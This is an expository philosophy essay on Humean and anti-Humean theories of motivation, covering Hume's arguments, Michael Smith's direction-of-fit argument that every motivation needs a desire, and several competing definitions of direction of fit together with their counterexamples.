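# Humean and anti-Humean theories of motivation and the direction-of-fit argument

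## The question: can belief move anyone to act without desire?

The Humean theory of motivation is the view that belief alone never moves anyone to act, and that every action also needs a desire, which is a separate state of mind from any belief. It is named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason by itself cannot produce an action. Anti-Humeans think that some beliefs, usually beliefs about what is right or what one has reason to do, can move a person who had no separate desire beforehand.

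A woman on a crowded train sees an old man swaying in the aisle, stands up and offers him her seat. A Humean would say that she wanted something (that the man be comfortable, or perhaps that the other passengers think well of her) and believed that standing up would bring it about. Without that desire, she would have stayed seated even with the same beliefs. An anti-Humean thinks she could have stood up because she believed she ought to. Anti-Humeans disagree about how this works, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains. Some think the belief moves her directly. Others think it produces a desire to give up the seat, and that the belief and desire then move her together.

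Asking her will not settle the matter. She would probably answer that he needed the seat more than she did, without mentioning a desire of hers or a belief about duty. People are also poor judges of what causes their own actions.

### Belief, desire and reasons

A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and evidence that the world is otherwise counts against it. Desire is harder to define. In a narrow sense it is felt wanting, such as wanting a cold drink on a hot day. In a wide sense it is any state that disposes a person to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the usual refinement of the wide sense, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The woman on the train could desire the man's comfort in this sense without feeling anything.

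The answer depends on what the Humean means by desire. If desire is felt wanting, the theory is clearly false, since people fill in tax returns without any such feeling. If it is whatever gets a person to act, the theory is true by definition and therefore uninformative. Holton (2009) argues in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* that desires need some distinctive feature before anyone can ask whether every action comes from a state with that feature.

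A bare disposition to act does not seem to be enough for desire. Dennis Stampe described a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. This belief disposes him to serve that way, even though he does not want to double-fault. In another case, a man switches on every radio he finds but takes no pleasure or satisfaction in it, and most people hesitate to say that he wants the radios on. Some philosophers conclude that desire must involve pleasure, at least in the prospect of getting the thing desired. Others keep the dispositional account but make its conditions stricter.

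An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and an instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means. A desire can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. On the Humean account, the woman's desire to stand up is instrumental and comes from an intrinsic desire plus a belief about means. Nearly everyone accepts that reasoning can produce instrumental desires in this way. Humeans and anti-Humeans disagree about whether the reasoning must start from an intrinsic desire.

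"Reason" also has two senses. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone. A motivating reason, as Humeans use the term, is the psychological state or pair of states that explains why someone acted. In Holton's example, a man is standing on another person's foot. He has a normative reason to get off, which is that it hurts the other person. His motivating reason for staying is his desire to hurt that person and his belief that standing there does so.

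Many philosophers now use "motivating reason" differently, to mean the consideration in light of which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates this with Othello, who deliberates about what Desdemona has done and not about his own beliefs. It describes the view that motivating reasons are mental states as a minority view today. Michael Smith, the best-known modern Humean, allows in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) that such considerations occupy the foreground of an agent's thinking, but argues that they move her only because of desires and beliefs in the background. The Humean question arises on either usage. If the woman's motivating reason was that the man needed the seat, we still have to explain which of her mental states allowed that fact to move her.

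### What Hume argued

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues by elimination that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". Reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as mathematics does, or discovers causes and effects from experience. Mathematics alone doesn't move anyone to act. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Causal reasoning shows how to get or avoid something, but a person who cares about neither the cause nor the effect has no use for knowing that they are connected. Hume concludes that reason can direct an impulse but does not produce it.

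Hume infers that reason cannot resist a passion either (by "passion" he means desires and emotions alike), because only a contrary impulse could hold a passion back and reason cannot produce one. In his view, people who describe a fight between reason and passion are really describing a fight between calm passions and violent ones. Benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children can all work so quietly that we know them mainly by their effects, and so we mistake them for reason. A Humean can therefore say that the woman on the train acted from calm benevolence, even if she felt no wish to help and only thought "I should get up". This answer may be too convenient, because a desire that shows itself only in the actions it is supposed to explain is hard to test for.

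An opponent can also object that the elimination skips the beliefs that matter most. The woman's belief that she ought to stand up is not obviously mathematics, and it is not about means to an end. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, in the third book of the *Treatise*, Hume insists that the understanding has only these two operations, so virtue, if reason discovers it, must be either a demonstrable relation or a matter of fact. He then argues that it cannot be a relation. A sapling that outgrows and kills its parent oak stands in the same relation to it as a murderous child to a parent, and nobody blames the sapling. So Hume's case about motivation rests partly on his view of what beliefs can be about. Someone who thinks that we can form beliefs about facts concerning what we have reason to do, and that there are such facts, can reject his argument at this point.

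His second argument starts from the claim that a passion has no "representative quality". When he is angry, he writes, he no more refers to some further object than when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall. Truth is agreement between a copy and what it copies. Since a passion copies nothing, it can be neither true nor false and cannot conflict with reason. We may call a passion unreasonable only when a false belief goes with it, either that its object exists or that some means will work. Hume therefore thinks that a man who would let the whole world perish to spare his finger a scratch need not be making any error of reason.

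The premise that passions and desires have no content is hard to defend as it stands. Anger is usually anger at someone, and on most current theories a desire is always a desire for some conceivable state of affairs. Modern Humeans therefore accept that desires have content, and distinguish them from beliefs by the way each state is supposed to match the world. Smith bases his defence of the Humean theory on this distinction.

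A third argument does not need that premise. Hume's opponents held that moral truths must move every rational will, including God's. Hume replies that they would have to prove a necessary connection between grasping such a truth and being moved by it. But we learn what causes what only from experience, and things considered in themselves are "entirely loose and independent of each other". So nobody can know in advance that a belief will bring a motive with it, whatever the belief is about. Smith borrows Hume's phrase "distinct existences" for the corresponding claim about belief and desire. This argument on its own shows less than Humeans sometimes want. If it works, no belief guarantees a motive, but some beliefs might still produce motives quite regularly, as a matter of fact about human beings.

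### Three theses under one name

Humeans have drawn at least three claims from these texts, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- **Necessity:** every motivation to act includes a desire.
- **Separability:** any belief can exist without any given desire, and any desire without any given belief.
- **No desires from beliefs alone:** reasoning cannot produce a new desire unless it starts from some desire the person already has.

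A philosopher can accept necessity and reject separability. If desiring something is just believing it good, then every action involves a desire, but the desire is a belief. The reverse is also possible. Russ Shafer-Landau thinks that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, though they may fail to in someone who is exhausted or severely depressed. He can accept that any belief and any desire could each exist without the other, and still deny that every action needs a desire.

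The usual Humean theory combines necessity and separability, which leaves open where desires come from. Smith accepts both theses, but he also thinks that a person who believes she would want something if she were fully rational will tend to start wanting it for its own sake. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu defends a stronger Humean theory, which adds that desires cannot come from beliefs alone. He counts anyone who rejects this addition as an anti-Humean, and that seems to include Smith.

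The two sides often agree that desire is necessary for action. May (2012) points out in *Moral judgment and motivation* that many anti-Humeans accept that a desire comes before normal action. He thinks the crucial question is whether the desire must also come before the belief about what one ought to do. In the train case, both sides can agree that the woman wanted to give up her seat by the time she stood. They disagree about whether she could have come to want this just by judging that she should.

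### Why the dispute matters in ethics

Hume's own use for his theory was an argument about morality. Morals move people to act, reason alone cannot, and so moral rules are not conclusions of reason. The modern version takes the form of three claims that are each plausible and seem unable to be true together. In the wording of Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, slightly simplified, they are:

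1. Moral judgements express beliefs about an objective matter of fact.
2. Someone who judges an action right is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
3. Motivation requires a desire and a belief about means, and the two are distinct existences.

If judging it right to give up a seat is a belief, and that judgement brings motivation with it, then a belief seems to motivate without desire, which the Humean theory rules out. Each of the main camps rejects one of these three claims. Non-cognitivists such as A. J. Ayer deny that moral judgements are beliefs. They hold that calling an action right expresses an attitude that already moves the speaker. Externalists such as Philippa Foot deny that moral judgement brings motivation with it, and hold that it moves only people who have a suitable desire, such as a desire to do what is right. Anti-Humeans such as John McDowell accept that moral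 judgements are beliefs and that they bring motivation with them, but reject the Humean theory.

The second claim is called motivational internalism. Its strong form, which hardly anyone now believes, holds that anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement has an overriding motive to act on it. The weak form requires only some motive, which other desires can outweigh and depression or weakness of will can defeat. Smith's version is weaker still and covers only people who are practically rational.

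The main evidence for internalism is that motivation follows changes of mind. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* gives the example of Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. If a friend argues her out of her view, we expect her to stop protesting. An externalist can explain this too, by supposing that Jones wants to do whatever is right and has changed her mind about what that is. Smith objects that this turns the good person into a kind of fetishist, who cares about rightness and only derivatively about the people she helps. Externalists reply that a person can want to do what is right and also care directly about her friends, which seems to me sound in substance.

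Externalists also point to the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgements but does not care. Internalists answer that such a person is insincere, irrational or does not grasp the moral words she uses. That answer is strained in some cases. Someone who has worked for the sick and poor for twenty years may decide that she has done enough and lose all motivation to continue, while still judging that she ought to. She need not be depressed, confused or lying. Externalism draws much of its appeal from cases like hers. *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression* (Swartzer 2015) describes the combination of externalism and the Humean theory as a dominant position in moral psychology.

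How much the three claims conflict depends on the strength of the internalism. If moral judgement motivated people without exception, no one could hold a moral belief without the matching desire, and separability would be false. If it motivates only rational people, others can still hold the belief without the desire. Smith uses this possibility to keep all three claims. On his account, to judge an action right is to believe that we would all want to do it if we were fully rational. A rational person who believes this will also want to do it, and that desire, together with a belief about means, moves her to act. Smith's solution is unavailable to anyone who accepts the third thesis, that beliefs alone can never give rise to a desire.

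### Motives and normative reasons

Another view with a similar name, the Humean theory of reasons, concerns normative reasons. Schroeder defines it in *The Humean Theory of Reasons* as the view that some psychological state of the agent, such as a desire, must explain every reason she has. If there will be dancing at a party, that is a reason for Ronnie to go because Ronnie likes to dance, but it may be no reason for someone who hates dancing.

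Philosophers often draw conclusions about reasons from the theory of motivation. They argue that a consideration can be a reason for someone only if it could motivate her, and that nothing can motivate her without a desire, so her reasons depend on her desires. This conclusion does not follow if the desires may be ones that she lacks now but would acquire by thinking rationally. Smith gives this reply in *The Moral Problem*, where a chapter defending the Humean theory of motivation comes just before one called "An Anti-Humean Theory of Normative Reasons".

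Suppose another passenger on the train sees the old man swaying and does not care at all. If the Humean theory of motivation is true, the passenger will stay seated unless he has or acquires some desire that standing up would serve, though he may still have a good reason to stand.

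## Smith's argument from having a goal to having a desire

Hume's arguments do not rule out that a belief about what one ought to do could move someone by itself. Many later philosophers still accepted the Humean theory. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, calls it "pretty standard" and notes that Smith describes it as a dogma. Smith (1987) tried to give it a proper argument in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, and restated that argument in *The Moral Problem* in 1994. He starts from the claim, which hardly anyone denies, that people who act for reasons have goals, and tries to show that anyone with a goal has a desire.

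### The shopping list and the detective's record

The argument relies on a contrast that the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town buying the things on a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The list and the detective's record may end up containing the same words. But suppose both include "butter" and the man has bought margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by changing the word in his record, but the shopper can't correct his by changing the list, because his mistake is in what he bought.

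Mark Platts applied this contrast to states of mind in *Ways of Meaning* (1979). He wrote that beliefs aim at truth, so a false belief has failed and its holder should discard it. Desires aim at being realised. If a farmer wants rain and the sky stays clear, so far nothing is wrong with his desire and he has no reason to give it up. Crudely, we should change our beliefs to fit the world and change the world to fit our desires. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

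Platts did not think this established the Humean theory. He remarked in the same passage that we do many things intentionally that we "apparently do not desire to perform". *How Moral Knowledge Motivates*, a Durham University doctoral thesis, examines Platts's version of the dilemma about the narrow and wide senses of "desire", which Smith's argument must overcome.

### The premises

Smith first defines a motivating reason. An agent has a motivating reason to do X if and only if there is some Y that she desires to do, she believes that by doing X she would do Y, and this desire and belief are appropriately related. Her reason consists of the desire and belief together. It explains what she does only if other things are equal, because she may have a stronger reason to do something else. In *On Humeans, Anti-Humeans, and Motivation*, Smith (2004) says that the Humean theory amounts to this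 definition.

The desire and belief must be "appropriately related" because someone can have both and fail to put them together. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, describes a man who wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, but has no desire to buy that painting. He is being irrational, and his belief and desire will not explain a purchase until he connects them.

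The argument that every motivating reason includes a desire then runs as follows.

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has, among other things, a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire something.
4. So anyone who has a motivating reason has, among other things, a desire.

Belief does not appear in these steps, but the Humean can easily explain why it belongs in the definition. A person with a goal will not act on it unless she has some idea of how to achieve it.

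Smith calls it a commonplace that motivating reasons involve goals, but everyday explanations of action often mention no goal. A driver says only "I pulled over because the police ordered me to." *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* takes this example from the philosopher Rüdiger Bittner and argues that people do not ordinarily explain actions by pairing beliefs with desires. It also reports a small survey in which Matthew Ratcliffe asked students what understanding other people consists of. In twenty-five responses, the word "belief" appeared twice and "desire" once.

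This is decent evidence that the Humean theory is not common sense, but it barely weakens the premise about goals. The driver pulled over on purpose and could tell us what he was trying to do. Emotional reactions are a harder case for the premise, because someone who kicks a broken printer in a rage may not be trying to achieve anything. A Humean can fairly reply that this person does not act for a reason and that the theory covers only actions done for reasons, but then the argument does not cover everything people do.

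The claim that only a desire can be a state the world must fit is much more contentious. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, grants that motivating reasons involve goals and that the world must fit those goals, but asks why the state of having a goal has to be a desire. Smith's answer depends on his account of what desires are.

### Desires as dispositions

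Smith needs the wide sense of desire, in which people can want things without feeling anything. He rejects the view that desires are feelings partly because people can be wrong about what they want. In an example from *The Moral Problem*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, a vain man goes to a certain shop because it has a mirror, but he is not conscious that this is why he goes. It is hard to see how he could fail to notice his desire to look in the mirror if it were a feeling, as a toothache is.

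Smith also points out that desires have objects, unlike mere sensations such as toothaches. A desire for rain is a desire that it rain, and rain would satisfy it. So even if a certain feeling accompanied every desire, we would still need to explain what makes one a desire for rain and another a desire for sunshine.

His alternative is a version of the dispositional account, on which many dispositions make up a single desire. The vain man is disposed to go to the shop if he believes that it has a mirror, to slow down beside a parked car if he believes that he can see himself in its window, and so on. Together these dispositions are a desire to look at himself because they all lead him to do what he believes will let him look at himself. A desire can also involve feelings. In his recent work, Smith holds that wanting something for its own sake includes a disposition to be pleased when imagining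 it, as well as the disposition to bring it about.

The same approach gives Smith a literal account of direction of fit. When a person has a perception that not-p, a belief that p "tends to go out of existence", while a desire that p "tends to endure" and disposes the person to bring it about that p. Sobel and Copp point out that this differs from Anscombe's contrast, which seems to have concerned where a mistake lies rather than what tends to happen. Smith offers only a rough test, and critics have found beliefs and desires that fail it. A Humean could replace it with another definition without changing the outline of the argument.

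Smith argues that having a goal involves having a desire. A person who has a goal is in a state that the world is supposed to fit. On Smith's account of direction of fit, that state must be a disposition to bring the goal about, and such a disposition is a desire.

### A walker with an empty bottle

A thirsty walker believes that there is water in her bottle and also wants there to be, so she has a belief and a desire with the same content. When she opens the bottle and sees that it is empty, she immediately loses the belief but keeps the desire. Her map shows a stream below the path, so she climbs down to fill the bottle.

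In terms of Smith's definition, X is climbing down to the stream and Y is filling the bottle. She desires to fill the bottle and believes that she would fill it if she climbed down. She has put the two together, and the pair is her motivating reason for leaving the path.

She is climbing down to fill the bottle, so she has a goal. The bottle does not yet match that goal, and the bottle needs to change, not the goal. If she responded to the empty bottle by ceasing to aim at a full one, as the detective responds to an error by altering his record, she would have misunderstood what it is to have a goal. So she is in a state that the world must fit. She remained in that state after seeing that the bottle was empty, and it led her to look for water. Smith says that desires behave this way, so she has a desire.

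Her belief about the stream explains why she went down the slope, but we need something else to explain why she goes on looking when it turns out to be false. If she reaches the bottom and finds only dry stones, she will give up the belief that there is water there, but she will still be after water and may try a farmhouse instead.

The example is easy for Humeans, since everyone agrees that thirst involves wanting water. Suppose instead that she is not thirsty, but her doctor has warned her about dehydration and she believes that she ought to drink something every hour. She finds the bottle empty and climbs down to the stream as before. Each step of the argument still applies. She has the goal of filling the bottle, she keeps that goal when she discovers that the bottle is empty, and she acts to achieve it, so by Smith's account she wants to fill the bottle.

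But this leaves open the same possibilities as the train case. She may have wanted to stay healthy all along, her belief that she ought to drink may have given her a new desire, or that belief may itself keep her looking for water. Humeans have to reject at least the last of these, and the argument does not yet provide a reason to do so.

### Does the argument prove the Humean theory?

The argument is logically valid, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Whether that conclusion is the Humean theory depends on what "desire" means in it.

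If a desire is simply any state that the world must fit, then anyone in such a state has a desire by definition, and Smith's conclusion is that everyone who acts for a reason is in some goal-directed state. An anti-Humean can accept this and say that, for the walker who is not thirsty, the goal-directed state is the walker's belief that she ought to drink.

If a desire is instead a goal-directed state distinct from any belief, the conclusion is the Humean theory. But the premise that goal-directed states are desires now implies that beliefs are never goal-directed, which the anti-Humean denies. Smith needs a further argument for this claim about beliefs.

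The difficulty is clear in Smith's treatment of hopes and wishes, which also seem to be states that the world should fit, although we would not normally call all of them desires. Smith does not regard this as a deep objection. He is willing to replace "desire" with "pro-attitude", a term that the American philosopher Donald Davidson introduced for wants, urges and many other attitudes in favour of doing something. In his lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare, Holton warns that this move could make the theory trivial again. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* goes further, arguing that Davidson's own view was a permissive kind of anti-Humeanism and that the Humean theory is always in danger of collapsing into it.

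On the broad reading, Smith's conclusion is that whenever someone acts for a reason, she is in a state that would have led her to use other means if her beliefs had been different. This is still informative about how people act, because a disposition can set the body in motion without being such a state. Someone who flicks a light switch out of habit during a power cut has a disposition to move her hand, but the habit will not lead her to look for candles when the room stays dark, as the goal of lighting the room would. However, the conclusion does not show that the state is separate from belief.

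Pettit (1987), in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation*, made a similar complaint within the year. He praised Smith for clarifying the debate, but thought Smith had missed the "really central issue" between the two sides and that his arguments would not settle it in favour of the Humeans. *Bare functional desire* (1989) later raised two cautions about the argument that desires cannot be beliefs, which it called "beguiling".

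Smith replied to Pettit in 1988. The Humean answer uses Smith's test. If a belief that p were also a desire that p, it would tend both to disappear and to persist when the person saw that not-p, and Smith calls the idea of such a state "plain incoherent". This argument applies to a state that is both a belief and a desire with the same content. The walker's belief, however, is that she *ought* to drink, while her goal is to drink. Seeing that she has not drunk anything gives her no reason to abandon the belief, so the test does not rule out that the belief could also motivate her. Smith also replies that a depressed person can keep such a belief while losing all motivation to act on it, which would show that the belief and the motivation are separate.

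### Explaining a desire without motivating it

In *Reason and Desire*, Smith considers the possibility that the walker's belief produces a separate desire. His main opponent there is Christine Korsgaard, who had argued that there might be rational principles that lead directly from beliefs to desires. For example, there might be a principle that we should want to help when we believe that someone wants something and that we could help her get it. If such principles exist, she thought, beliefs can be motives.

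Smith allows that there may be such principles but denies that the beliefs would be motives. He compares them with the beliefs from which we draw ordinary conclusions. Someone who believes that it is Sunday, and that the library closes on Sundays, concludes that the library is closed. The first two beliefs explain the third, but they are not her *motives* for holding it. A person with a motive for believing something is usually engaged in wishful thinking. Similarly, a belief that one ought to drink might rationally explain a desire to drink without being a motive for it, because a motive has to include a goal and the belief does not. Smith therefore objects to Thomas Nagel's use of "motivated" for desires that arise from recognising reasons.

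Smith therefore thinks that even rationalists, who derive the requirements of morality from requirements of reason, should agree that beliefs are never motives. He insists that this point is substantive and not just verbal, since explaining an action by its goal differs from explaining a conclusion by the beliefs that support it.

The distinction is real, but it makes Smith's conclusion much less of a threat to anti-Humeans. If the walker's belief can give her a desire that she did not have in any form before, reason can get people to do things that serve none of their earlier desires. Many anti-Humeans wanted to show exactly this, and they can agree to call only the resulting desire a "motive". Sinhababu, a Humean, objects that if reasoning can change desires without starting from other desires, reason looks like the master of the passions rather than their slave.

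### Unconscious desires and unfalsifiability

People often seem to do things they do not want to do. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* mentions getting out of bed, doing chores and keeping burdensome promises. G. F. Schueler imagines himself trudging to the last committee meeting of the year on a sunny Friday afternoon, thinking that he has no desire at all to go.

A Humean will say that he does want to go, perhaps because he wants to stay on good terms with his colleagues. If he insists that he wants much more to stay outside, the Humean can say that this desire only *feels* stronger. The Humean can give a similar answer when depressed people say that they badly want to do something but have no motivation to do it. They may have some motivation too weak for them to notice.

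Each of these answers may be correct. Smith's vain man shows that people can act on desires they are unaware of, and people can certainly misjudge how strong their desires are. But a Humean who can always appeal to both facts has made the argument unfalsifiable, because no report or behaviour could count as a counterexample. If someone acts without any apparent desire, the Humean can reply that she must have had an unconscious one, and if she has a desire that does not seem to move her, that it must be moving her too weakly for her to tell.

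The charge is stronger in some cases than in others. We can test whether the vain man has an unconscious desire to look at himself by moving the mirror to the shop next door. If he starts going there instead, we have evidence of the desire that does not depend on accepting the Humean theory. Such a test is harder to find for the walker who is not thirsty. Suppose her doctor withdraws the warning and she no longer drinks every hour. Humeans and anti-Humeans would both expect this, but a Humean will say that she wanted to stay healthy and no longer believes that drinking so often will help, while an anti-Humean will say that she no longer believes that she ought to drink.

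Unfalsifiability is a problem for this defence of the Humean theory, but not necessarily for the theory itself. A Humean could give up the argument from goals and defend the theory as the simplest explanation of how people behave. She would then need to describe behaviour that would count against it.

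## What "direction of fit" means, and whether any definition works

Smith's argument depends on the claim that only desires are states that the world must fit. "Fit" is a metaphor, so a Humean who relies on it needs a definition that separates beliefs from desires without assuming that we can already tell them apart. To answer anti-Humeans, the definition must also show that no state could have both directions of fit.

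Some definitions describe what beliefs and desires tend to do, or what causes them. Others are normative, and concern what a person ought to do when her beliefs or desires don't match the world. Platts's remark that we should change our beliefs to fit the world is normative, while Smith's test is descriptive. As Law explains, Smith has a reason to avoid the word "ought", because he later uses desires to analyse judgements about what people ought to do. His analysis would be circular if he had already used "ought" to define desire.

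### Smith's test and the problem of appearances

On Smith's test, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-p, but a desire that p does not. As Smith predicts, when the thirsty walker looked into her empty bottle, she stopped believing that there was water in it but still wanted there to be.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, ask what state of mind she entered when she looked. If it was the belief that the bottle was empty, Smith's account is circular, because it explains what a belief is by saying that contrary *beliefs* make it go away. It doesn't help to say that she perceived that the bottle was empty, because we wouldn't say that unless she also believed it. This is presumably why Smith writes of a perception "with the content that" not-p, by which he means how things appear to her,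 whether or not she trusts the appearance.

But an appearance that someone does not trust does not tend to change her beliefs. On a hot day a dry road often looks wet in the distance, but an experienced driver has no tendency to stop believing that it is dry. So Smith's test is circular if the new state is a belief or includes one, and it gives the wrong results if the new state is only an appearance.

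Smith could reply that a disposition can exist without showing itself. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, even though a lump will not dissolve if the water is already saturated. Law answers this reply with the Müller-Lyer illusion. A teacher draws two lines with a metre-stick, checks that they are equal in length, and then adds the arrowheads that make them look unequal. She still believes that they are equal, and Law sees no reason to think that her belief is disposed to disappear and that something is preventing it from doing so. A defender of Smith could say that her measurement is preventing it, since someone who had not measured the lines would probably change his mind. But the measurement has this effect only because she believes its result, so the defender has used the notion of belief again.

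Sobel and Copp describe several other people whose beliefs fail the test. Fred remains sure that it won't rain, though he admits that the black clouds overhead make it look as if it will. Nicole still believes in God, though she allows that the existence of evil makes it appear that there is no God. On Smith's test, they would seem only to wish that these things were true, not to believe them. Jim believes that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance could weaken his conviction. Smith might say that Jim would give up the belief if he perceived that 2 + 2 is not 4, but it is hard to know what such a perception would be.

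Some desires fail in the opposite way. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, but only while they are winning. Her desire that they do well fades as soon as she sees them doing badly, so on Smith's test it looks like a belief that they will do well. It doesn't help to redescribe her desire as one to support whichever team wins, because she can satisfy that desire only by coming to want some particular team to win, and this second desire still fails the test. Law adds a more serious example from the economist Amartya Sen, who reported that Indian women typically rated their own health higher than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. Sen attributed this to the women knowing they had less access to health care and adjusting to it. If he is right, some of them had stopped wanting better care because they could see that they would not get it.

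Smith suggests handling some awkward desires by looking at how people would bet. Someone who wants p should be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery that offers p as a prize. This test doesn't capture Sue's current desire for the 49ers to win, because she wants them to beat their opponents in a real contest, and a lottery that awarded them the victory wouldn't give her that. People also want things that they think nobody has the power to award.

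Sobel and Copp also consider two ways to repair the test, and find problems with both. The first is to require that the new state be a perception that the person treats as evidence for not-p. This gives better results for the driver, who does not treat the shimmer on the road as evidence of water, but to treat something as evidence is already to have a belief about it. The second is to let the new state be any state with the content not-p, so nobody has to say whether it is a belief. A contrary belief would then drive out a belief, while a desire could survive both contrary beliefs and contrary desires, since people often have conflicting desires. But other states of mind cause trouble for this version. A new desire not to visit Paris may drive out an *intention* to visit Paris, which is not a belief. And someone who becomes content never to have seen Paris may well stop wanting to see it.

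### Could one state pass both halves of the test?

Even if Smith's test sorts ordinary beliefs from ordinary desires, it might not exclude a state that belongs in both categories. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, points out that the test involves three dispositions: to disappear when the person has a contrary perception, to persist despite one, and to get the person to act. Smith gives the first to belief and the other two to desire, but the first is incompatible only with the second. A patient's confidence that she will recover might get her to do her exercises every morning, and might also vanish if she saw a bad scan. A Humean will reasonably say that she does the exercises because she also wants to recover, but this does not follow from the definition.

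*A State of Besire* (2021) uses hope to make a similar point (a "besire" is a state with both directions of fit). A novelist who has sold twenty copies hopes to win the Nobel Prize. His hope can survive strong evidence that he won't win, as a desire would, but it tends to disappear once the committee announces another winner, as a belief would. The paper therefore revises Smith's test so that a state is belief-like if it tends to disappear given evidence against p, and desire-like if it tends to persist given such evidence. Hope can be both because the evidence may be more or less conclusive.

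The revised test counts too many states as desire-like. Most beliefs survive weak evidence against them, so most would pass both halves of the test. The example is still a problem for Smith. He counts hopes among the states that the world must fit, but on his own test the novelist's hope behaves like a belief when the announcement comes.

David Velleman gives another descriptive definition, which does not mention perceptions. He distinguishes belief from choice by the direction of causation. The world causes us to have beliefs that represent it, while a choice causes what it represents. The water in a bottle causes the walker to believe that it is there, and her choice to fill the bottle causes the bottle to be full. Frost objects that some beliefs also cause what they represent, such as a person's belief that his relationship is failing. And tomorrow's rain does not cause today's belief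 that it will rain. On Velleman's more careful view, mechanisms that track the truth regulate our beliefs. This accounts for the belief about rain, but it leaves little of the original contrast, because it relates a belief causally to a mechanism and a choice to its outcome.

### Humberstone's background intentions

The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone proposed in 1992 that direction of fit comes from a person's intentions about her own states of mind. In his notation, "B" stands for belief, "W" for wanting, "¬" for "not", and the stroke for "given that":

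- **Belief:** Intend (¬Bp / ¬p)
- **Desire:** Intend (p / Wp)

On this view, someone who believes that p has a background intention not to believe it if it is false, and someone who wants p has a background intention that p should come about, given that she wants it. The walker intends not to believe that there is water in her bottle if there isn't any, and this intention is part of what makes her state a belief. She also intends that there be water in the bottle, given that she wants some there, and this is part of what makes her other state a desire.

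Humberstone has a good reason for choosing intention over a weaker attitude. A frightened patient might be much happier if she believed that her operation was certain to succeed, and she might even want to believe it, but her belief would still be mistaken if it were false. So the standard beliefs have to meet can't come from what we want to believe or think it valuable to believe.

Stubborn beliefs are also less of a problem for Humberstone's account than for Smith's, because people do not always carry out their intentions. Fred may intend not to hold false beliefs about the weather and hold one anyway. But Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that Humberstone faces a problem like the standard one for Smith, and it is easy to find desires that do not fit the formula. A man who has given up drinking may badly want a whisky without any intention, background or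 otherwise, of having one. Humberstone saw this difficulty. According to Frost, he replied that "intend" is not quite the right word, since intentions involve too much commitment. He does not supply a better one. Frost jokingly calls the missing attitude a "humberstention" and complains that we know almost nothing about it.

Humberstone's account is also circular. An intention is itself a state that the world is supposed to fit, so he explains both directions of fit by means of one of them. He acknowledges this and does not think that every circular explanation is worthless. Learning how beliefs and desires are related to intentions might be illuminating, but a Humean can't use the account to show what makes a state desire-like in the first place. The account also seems to require too much of simpler minds. A dog can believe that there is food in its bowl, but it is hard to believe that the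 dog has an intention about its own beliefs.

### Normative definitions

Smith and Humberstone both look to a person's psychology for the difference between belief and desire. A normative account starts instead from what the person ought to do. The simplest version says that a belief ought to be true and that the world ought to match a desire. The claim about desire is plainly wrong if the "ought" is moral, since there is no moral reason for the world to match a desire to murder someone out of curiosity.

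One could retreat to the claim that a belief ought to be true, whereas nothing is wrong with a desire merely because the thing desired has not happened. But a desire can be satisfied or unsatisfied, much as a belief can be true or false, so this version relies on a distinction between truth and satisfaction. Sobel and Copp object that "direction of fit" was supposed to explain that distinction.

Nick Zangwill's 1998 account avoids that difficulty by relating beliefs and desires to other states of mind. A state is a belief that p only if the perceptual experience that p would make the state rational. It is a desire that p only if the state would by itself make it rational to intend to bring p about. Seeming to see water in her bottle makes it rational for the walker to believe there is water in it, and wanting water in the bottle makes it rational for her to intend to fill it.

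Sobel and Copp think that the hot road causes as much trouble for Zangwill as for Smith. The road looks wet, but the experienced driver should not believe that it is. Zangwill has a better reply than Smith does. He can say that the look of the road gives the driver *some* reason to believe that it is wet, but that the driver's knowledge of hot roads outweighs it. It is easier to accept that an outweighed reason still exists than that the driver has a tendency that never has any effect. Beliefs about mathematics are harder for Zangwill, because there doesn't seem to be any perceptual experience that there is no largest prime number.

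Their other objection applies to every normative account. They think that a state has to meet certain standards *because* it is a belief, so those standards can't be what makes it one. Similarly, facts other than its wrongness make a killing a murder, and those facts explain why it is wrong. If beliefs should track the world and desires need not, some non-normative difference between them must explain why. A defender of Zangwill might answer that some things get their nature from rules. A chess piece is a bishop because of how players are allowed to move it, not because of its shape. But people made up the rules of chess, and nobody made up the rules for belief in the same way, so the comparison is at best incomplete.

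Gregory's definition is the most promising of this group. On this definition, beliefs are states we have reason to change in light of the world, and desires are states that give us reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes the exact condition for desire, which is that if p is not the case, the state gives the person a "subjective reason" to make it the case. A subjective reason is roughly a reason from the person's own point of view, and it need not be a good one. When the walker finds the bottle empty, she has reason to drop her belief that there is water in it, and her desire gives her a reason to fill it.

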